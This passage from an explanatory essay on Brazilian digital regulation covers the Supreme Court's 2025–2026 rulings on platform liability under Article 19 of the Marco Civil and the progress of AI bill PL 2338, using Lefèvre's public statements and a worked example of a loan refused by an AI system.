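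The distinction doesn't cover the removals. If a boy posts a threat and the police ask a platform to delete it, the content is still his, even though the platform's algorithm may have spread it, and no judge has reviewed it. Lefèvre objected to something similar in Macron's proposal.

An exception for content that is obviously illegal and immediately dangerous could reconcile the two positions. The Marco Civil already has one for intimate images, in Article 21. Lefèvre stressed unequivocal illegality and wanted an end date, which suggests that she saw the ordinance as a similarly narrow exception to a rule she still accepted. This is an inference, because she did not mention Article 19 in the published interview. She may instead have lost patience with the companies after the pandemic and two elections.

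### The Supreme Court's new rules

Lefèvre was no longer a member of CGI.br when the committee again defended Article 19, in its *Nota pública sobre a constitucionalidade do Artigo 19 do Marco Civil*, before the STF heard the case. The committee wanted the court to keep the article for internet services in general but to allow more liability for platforms that do not act as neutral intermediaries. Its representative made the same distinction between neutral and active intermediaries in oral argument, which NIC.br published.

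One of the two cases began when a teacher sued over a social network community about her. According to STF's *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*, the courts ordered the platform to delete the community and compensate her, and it appealed, arguing that it had obeyed the order to delete. On 26 June 2025 the justices ruled eight to three that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional because it did not protect fundamental rights and democracy well enough. They revised the details in June 2026. The rules now depend on the kind of content and how it spreads, according to WILMap's *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987*, an entry in Stanford University's database of internet liability law.

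| Content or service | When the platform can be liable |
|---|---|
| Attacks on a person's honour | If it disobeys a court order |
| Email, private messages and closed video or voice meetings; services that do not interfere with the flow of information | If it disobeys a court order |
| Other crimes and unlawful acts; accounts reported as fake | If it fails to remove them after a notice, unless a careful review leaves reasonable doubt that they are unlawful |
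| Unlawful content in paid advertisements, paid promotion or artificially generated distribution | Even without a notice, unless it proves that it acted diligently and in time |
| Mass circulation of listed serious content, such as terrorism, child sexual abuse material or incitement to suicide | If its systems fail; one post is not enough |
| Online marketplaces | Under consumer law |

Ana, the baker whose neighbour lied about her on a social network, gains little because the lie attacks her honour, and she still needs a court order before the platform becomes liable. If the neighbour had instead opened a fake account in the bakery's name, her own notice to the platform could be enough to make it liable. If he had paid the platform to promote the lie, lawyers could argue over whether the rule on honour or the rule on paid promotion takes precedence.

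Much of what Lefèvre complained about in the 2018 election passed through WhatsApp, where the court's exception for private messages leaves protected conversations under the old rule. The new rules apply much more to the public parts of social networks than to the private groups where relatives forward headlines to each other.

In June 2026 the justices ruled on thirteen requests for clarification. Trench Rossi Watanabe's *Brazilian Supreme Court refines its decision on application providers' liability* (2026) explains that they explicitly made a platform's liability depend on fault. They also allowed platforms and users to ask a judge to stop the removal of content on the serious list. But a platform that wrongly ignores a notice now shares full liability with the person who posted the content, whereas under Article 21 it was only secondarily liable.

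The justices did not say what a valid notice must contain or how quickly a platform must respond to one, so companies facing lawsuits may still delete too much. The defence of reasonable doubt helps a company that can afford reviewers and record their decisions, but a small forum may find it cheaper to delete whatever somebody complains about.

The government had meanwhile begun to regulate by decree. Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 12.975, de 20 de maio de 2026* (2026) amended the 2016 decree that contains the exceptions to net neutrality, and added duties for platforms. The government also put the ANPD in charge of enforcing the new obligations. CGI.br welcomed this and did not think the decrees endangered free expression, since they required clear criteria for removal and a way to contest it. The court gave platforms 60 days from 18 June, until mid-August, to put the duties on serious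 content into practice.

Months before the judgment, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) argued that better liability rules would not be enough without broader legislation and a democratic regulator. Brazil now has those rules and an authority to enforce some of them, but they do not replace the broader legislation, which Congress has yet to pass.

Lefèvre has made no known public comment on the ruling. The rules on paid promotion and failing systems fit her view that platforms should be responsible for their own acts, and the use of consumer law for marketplaces is close to her general approach to online services. The notice rule fits her views less well, because a company must decide without a judge whether a user has broken the law, and the rule covers far more than the threats of violence for which she accepted removal without a court order in 2023.

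## Artificial intelligence and Brazil's AI bill, 2018 to 2026

### What Lefèvre has said about AI

Lefèvre has said little in public about artificial intelligence, mostly while discussing other subjects. In a 2018 report on the Internet Governance Forum, she raised the issue of AI being used on personal data without rules on ethics, discrimination or the steering of people's behaviour. The rest of her pages on AI summarise other speakers, so they are not evidence of her own opinion.

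She returned to the subject in April 2023, in the interview in which she backed the government's order on threats to schools. She told Itabira Online that social networks are private companies, but that their algorithms control the flow of information, which gives them immense power. She said that algorithmic systems and AI, combined with the companies' control of the world market, called for public regulation. Much of this argument depends on the companies' size. A local newspaper might use the same kind of software to recommend articles, but it doesn't control what a whole country reads. Her reasoning therefore supports rules for dominant platforms more directly than it supports the rules Brazil's AI bill would create for every risky use of AI.

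In 2025 APC interviewed her and Oona Castro for Instituto Nupef, one of its Brazilian members, about the STF's June ruling on Article 19. They said the court had ignored the Marco Civil's distinction between users' content and platforms' acts. They also worried about letting companies decide what people may publish. They mentioned AI once, saying that illegal content on social networks was harming children and adolescents in particular, "especially now" that AI was advancing.

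Their main remedy was to enforce existing law. They argued that the Consumer Code, electoral law and the child protection statute already make platforms accountable, and that the authorities should have applied them long ago. They also wanted rules on algorithmic practices that would require platforms to report regularly on content removals and give regulators and researchers access to data. But people can use the older laws only if they know that a machine made a decision about them and can find out why.

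In August 2026 Lefèvre again discussed court decisions against technology companies, in Brasil de Fato's *‘Não estão acima do bem e do mal’* (2026). She has no known public statement on PL 2338, the AI bill, but Congress has held so many hearings on it that a remark could have gone unreported. Her known statements also do not address whether people could lose control of very advanced AI systems.

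### The bill the Senate passed

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the bill (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). A commission of legal experts had written the first draft. On 24 April 2024 the rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, presented a new version. Two weeks later, the technology policy institute ITS Rio sent comments on a few issues, saying the deadline was too short to cover more, and asked for much wider public participation (*Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023*, 2024). The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, after nearly 200 amendments and an agreement between the parties, Brasil de Fato (2024) reported.

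The bill regulates AI mainly according to its use, so the same software can fall under light rules when it sorts holiday photographs and strict rules when it sorts job applicants.

The bill would ban developing or using AI with the purpose of inducing people to behave in ways that damage health, safety or fundamental rights, or of exploiting their vulnerabilities. It would also ban autonomous weapons, systems that help create child sexual abuse material, and systems that predict from a person's character or past behaviour whether they will commit a crime. Public authorities could not rank people by their social behaviour to decide, illegitimately or disproportionately, who gets services. Live biometric identification in public places, such as facial recognition, would be banned too, but with exceptions that cover much of what police would want it for, including finding missing people and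 recapturing fugitives.

Below the banned uses, the bill lists high-risk ones, including hiring and dismissal, school admissions, medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles, the work of the courts, and decisions on who gets essential services. Regulators could add to the list. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, would have separate duties. Systems that generate synthetic content would have to attach an identifier so that others could check where the content came from.

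An earlier draft also listed as high-risk the systems that recommend online content on a large scale to maximise the time people spend on a service. Senators removed that entry in December 2024, and the bill leaves AI content moderation and recommendation to separate legislation. PL 2630, the obvious candidate for that legislation, had stalled by then. The exclusion of these systems matters more for Lefèvre's concerns than anything else in the bill, because she had said in 2023 that platforms profit from the engagement that hateful and violent content attracts.

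The ban on inducing harmful behaviour would probably not fill the gap, because a platform could argue that the purpose of its system is to keep people watching and that any harm is a side effect.

In *Antropologia da regulação algorítmica*, Kalil studies the bill through its disputed categories, such as "risk", "rights" and "governance". These categories are worth fighting over because they affect companies' legal duties. For example, when senators removed recommendation systems from the bill's high-risk list, the systems' owners escaped the duties attached to that category, even though the technology had not changed.

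### A refused loan

Denise sews clothes at home and applies to her bank for a loan to buy a better machine. An AI system rejects her application within seconds.

Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, already lets a bank customer request a review of a fully automated decision, expressly including one about her credit profile. She can also ask which criteria the bank used, although the bank can withhold trade secrets. But in 2019 President Bolsonaro vetoed a requirement that a person do the review, so the bank can use another automated system for it.

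The AI bill would give her some rights whatever the level of risk. The bank would have to tell her that she was dealing with an AI system, protect her personal data, and avoid unlawful discrimination.

Denise would have stronger rights only if the system counts as high-risk. The 2023 draft listed credit scoring as high-risk, but the Senate's version has no separate entry for it, so she would have to rely on the entry for essential public and private services. The bank could argue that a loan for a sewing machine is an ordinary commercial product, and she could answer that she cannot earn a living without it. Regulators would have to settle the point, and until they did, neither the bank nor its customers would know whether the stronger rights applied.

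If the system is high-risk, the duties begin before Denise applies. The bank and the company that developed the software would have to keep records, test the system's reliability and take steps against discriminatory bias. They would also need an algorithmic impact assessment describing the system's risks, its benefits and the measures taken to reduce harm. In many Brazilian cities, postcodes are closely linked to race. If the tests show that the software refuses far more applicants from certain postcodes, even when their incomes and payment records match those of approved applicants, the bank should correct the system before using it, and update the assessment as it learns more. It would have to publish the assessment's conclusions, apart from trade secrets.

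After the refusal, Denise could ask for an explanation, contest the decision and have a human review it. The bill makes human review depend on the context, the risk and the state of the technology, so the bank could argue that a full review is impractical. A review would also be of little use to her if the employee only confirmed the score, so the reviewer needs the time and authority to change the result.

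If Denise now wants compensation, the bill leaves her claim under the existing liability rules of the Consumer Code, so she would not have to prove carelessness. This fits Lefèvre's approach well. Denise would still need to show more than a refusal, because nobody is entitled to a loan. She might argue that the system discriminated against her by postcode. If the way the system works made her case excessively hard to prove, the judge would have to shift the burden of proof to the bank. That rule may help her most, since the bank has the data and she has only a message on her phone.

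### The ANPD as coordinator

The bill would set up a national system, the SIA, in which existing agencies supervise AI in their own fields and the ANPD coordinates them. In Denise's case, the Central Bank would supervise the lending system, and the ANPD would issue general rules and keep its power over her personal data. The ANPD would also supervise uses of AI that fall outside any other agency's field. Companies that broke the law could face fines of up to 2% of their Brazilian revenue, capped at R$50 million for each violation, and regulators could suspend a system.

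Spreading the work like this makes sense, because a medical regulator knows more about diagnosis than the ANPD does. The drawback is that the agencies may fail to coordinate, which Lefèvre complained in 2021 had happened with net neutrality enforcement. Unlike the neutrality rules, the bill makes one body responsible for coordination, but a coordinator with a small staff may struggle to direct the Central Bank. The ANPD, which only became independent of the presidency in 2022, has since also taken on children's online safety and the new platform decrees.

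The government has sent Congress a complementary bill to create the SIA, according to Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026). The likely reason is that only the executive may propose new duties for federal agencies. President Temer gave a similar reason in 2018 when he vetoed the chapter creating the ANPD. A court challenge to the SIA on that ground could leave the AI law without its enforcers.

### The Coalition's case and the objections

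Coalizão Direitos na Rede set out its position in August 2023, while the Senate was still working on the first text. Its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei n° 2338/2023* (2023) argues that AI can reproduce society's structural discrimination, including racist and colonial views, and that regulation is a fundamental way to prevent this. It asks for "active responsibility", which means building transparency and diversity into a system from its conception and design. On this view, Denise's bank should check for the postcode problem before it refuses anyone, rather than wait for a lawsuit.

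The note raises the same concern about discrimination that Lefèvre expressed in 2018. There is no evidence that she helped write it, and her 2023 argument about AI focused more on the power of a few companies.

The Coalition also presented regulation as a way to make AI useful for innovation, education, science and public administration. Much of industry disagreed about the effect on innovation and argued its case when the bill reached the Chamber of Deputies. Deputies requested hearings on how the bill would affect Brazil's competitiveness and on the difficulties companies might have meeting its technical and legal obligations (Capital Digital, 2025). Their proposed guests included the National Confederation of Industry and the AI association Abria. At a hearing in June 2025, the technology companies' association Brasscom urged deputies to look beyond the European model (Brasscom, *Conceitos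 de IA e Modelos de Regulação*, 2025).

Ferreira (2025) raised a different objection a week later. In *Proteção dos direitos fundamentais e novas tecnologias*, he told the committee that a national strategy should come before regulation and guide it. He treated neither regulation nor innovation as an end in itself, and compared the two extremes of the debate to flat-earth beliefs. The advice is reasonable, but strategies take years, and banks and employers are already using AI to make decisions about people.

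In May 2026 Jornal Empresas & Negócios published a harsher criticism, that a law meant to provide predictability could do the opposite if deputies left the text unchanged. Denise's loan partly supports this argument. Her bank cannot tell from the bill whether its lending system is high-risk, and it could end up following guidance from two regulators. However, the uncertainty comes partly from senators taking credit off the high-risk list, which made the bill less strict but also less clear. Putting it back would make clear that lending systems are high-risk, which banks probably don't want.

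Supporters of the bill replied to its critics in July 2025. Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) dismissed some of the predictions about it as "fallacious prophecies" and presented regulating and developing AI as an urgent matter of national sovereignty. They described a debate in which people feared AI would amplify Brazil's inequalities or deepen its dependence on foreign technology. Laura Schertel Mendes had been rapporteur of the commission that wrote the first draft, so she was partly defending her own work.

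The point about inequality is stronger than the one about dependence. Testing for bias could directly help people like Denise, but compliance rules don't create a Brazilian AI industry, and Google can pay for lawyers and auditors more easily than a start-up in Recife can. The bill tries to address this with support for Brazilian technology and public policies to promote AI research and the use of AI in health and education, according to a summary by the engineers' union SEESP. Companies could also test products under a regulator's supervision before selling them widely. Whether these measures would offset the cost of compliance depends on how much money the government provides and how many systems regulators classify as high-risk.

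### In the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, and a special committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September. Data Privacy Brasil's report on the hearings (2025) found that they pointed towards a Brazilian approach, different from both American self-regulation and Europe's more centralised model, and that regulation and innovation complement each other. But Data Privacy Brasil had taken a side. It sent the committee its own proposals, *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025), and one of its founders, Bruno Bioni, defended the bill with Mendes. Industry witnesses might have summarised the hearings differently.

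On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote. He said that deputies were still drafting their text and needed to talk to the Senate first, according to Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Motta had a practical reason to seek an agreement, because if the Chamber changes the bill, it goes back to the senators, who can reject the changes and restore their own version.

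By July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. Startupi complained in *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) that this left companies without a general law while they had to adapt immediately to strict rules from the electoral court. The delay therefore left a court to regulate one use of AI under time pressure during the campaign.

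In August, PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) reported that the bill's rapporteur in the Chamber, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still working on technology policy during his own campaign. Another unresolved dispute was whether AI companies should pay journalists and other creators for the material their systems use. Congress's advisory council on communication debated it on 3 August, according to Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026).

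Meanwhile, the Chamber's science and technology committee advanced narrower bills. In June it approved one on the rights of AI consumers. According to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), the bill covers transparency, human review of automated decisions, data deletion and audits for algorithmic discrimination. It could help Denise more than PL 2338 if it gave her human review without making her prove that a loan is an essential service. It is also closer to Lefèvre's consumer-law approach.

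In August the same committee approved a change to the Marco Civil that would apply data protection rules to the data AI systems use (Gazeta Digital, *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*, 2026). The change may add less than it appears to, because the LGPD already covers personal data whatever technology a company uses to process it. Neither committee vote made the proposals law.

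On 1 October 2026, PL 2338 was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Days earlier, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had dismissed AI regulation at a meeting, which gave Brazilian opponents of the bill another argument. No vote is known to have taken place since then, so as of December 2026 Brazil still appears to have no general AI law. The Chamber's rules preserve proposals from the Senate when a Congress ends, so the deputies who take office in February 2027 can take the bill up again.
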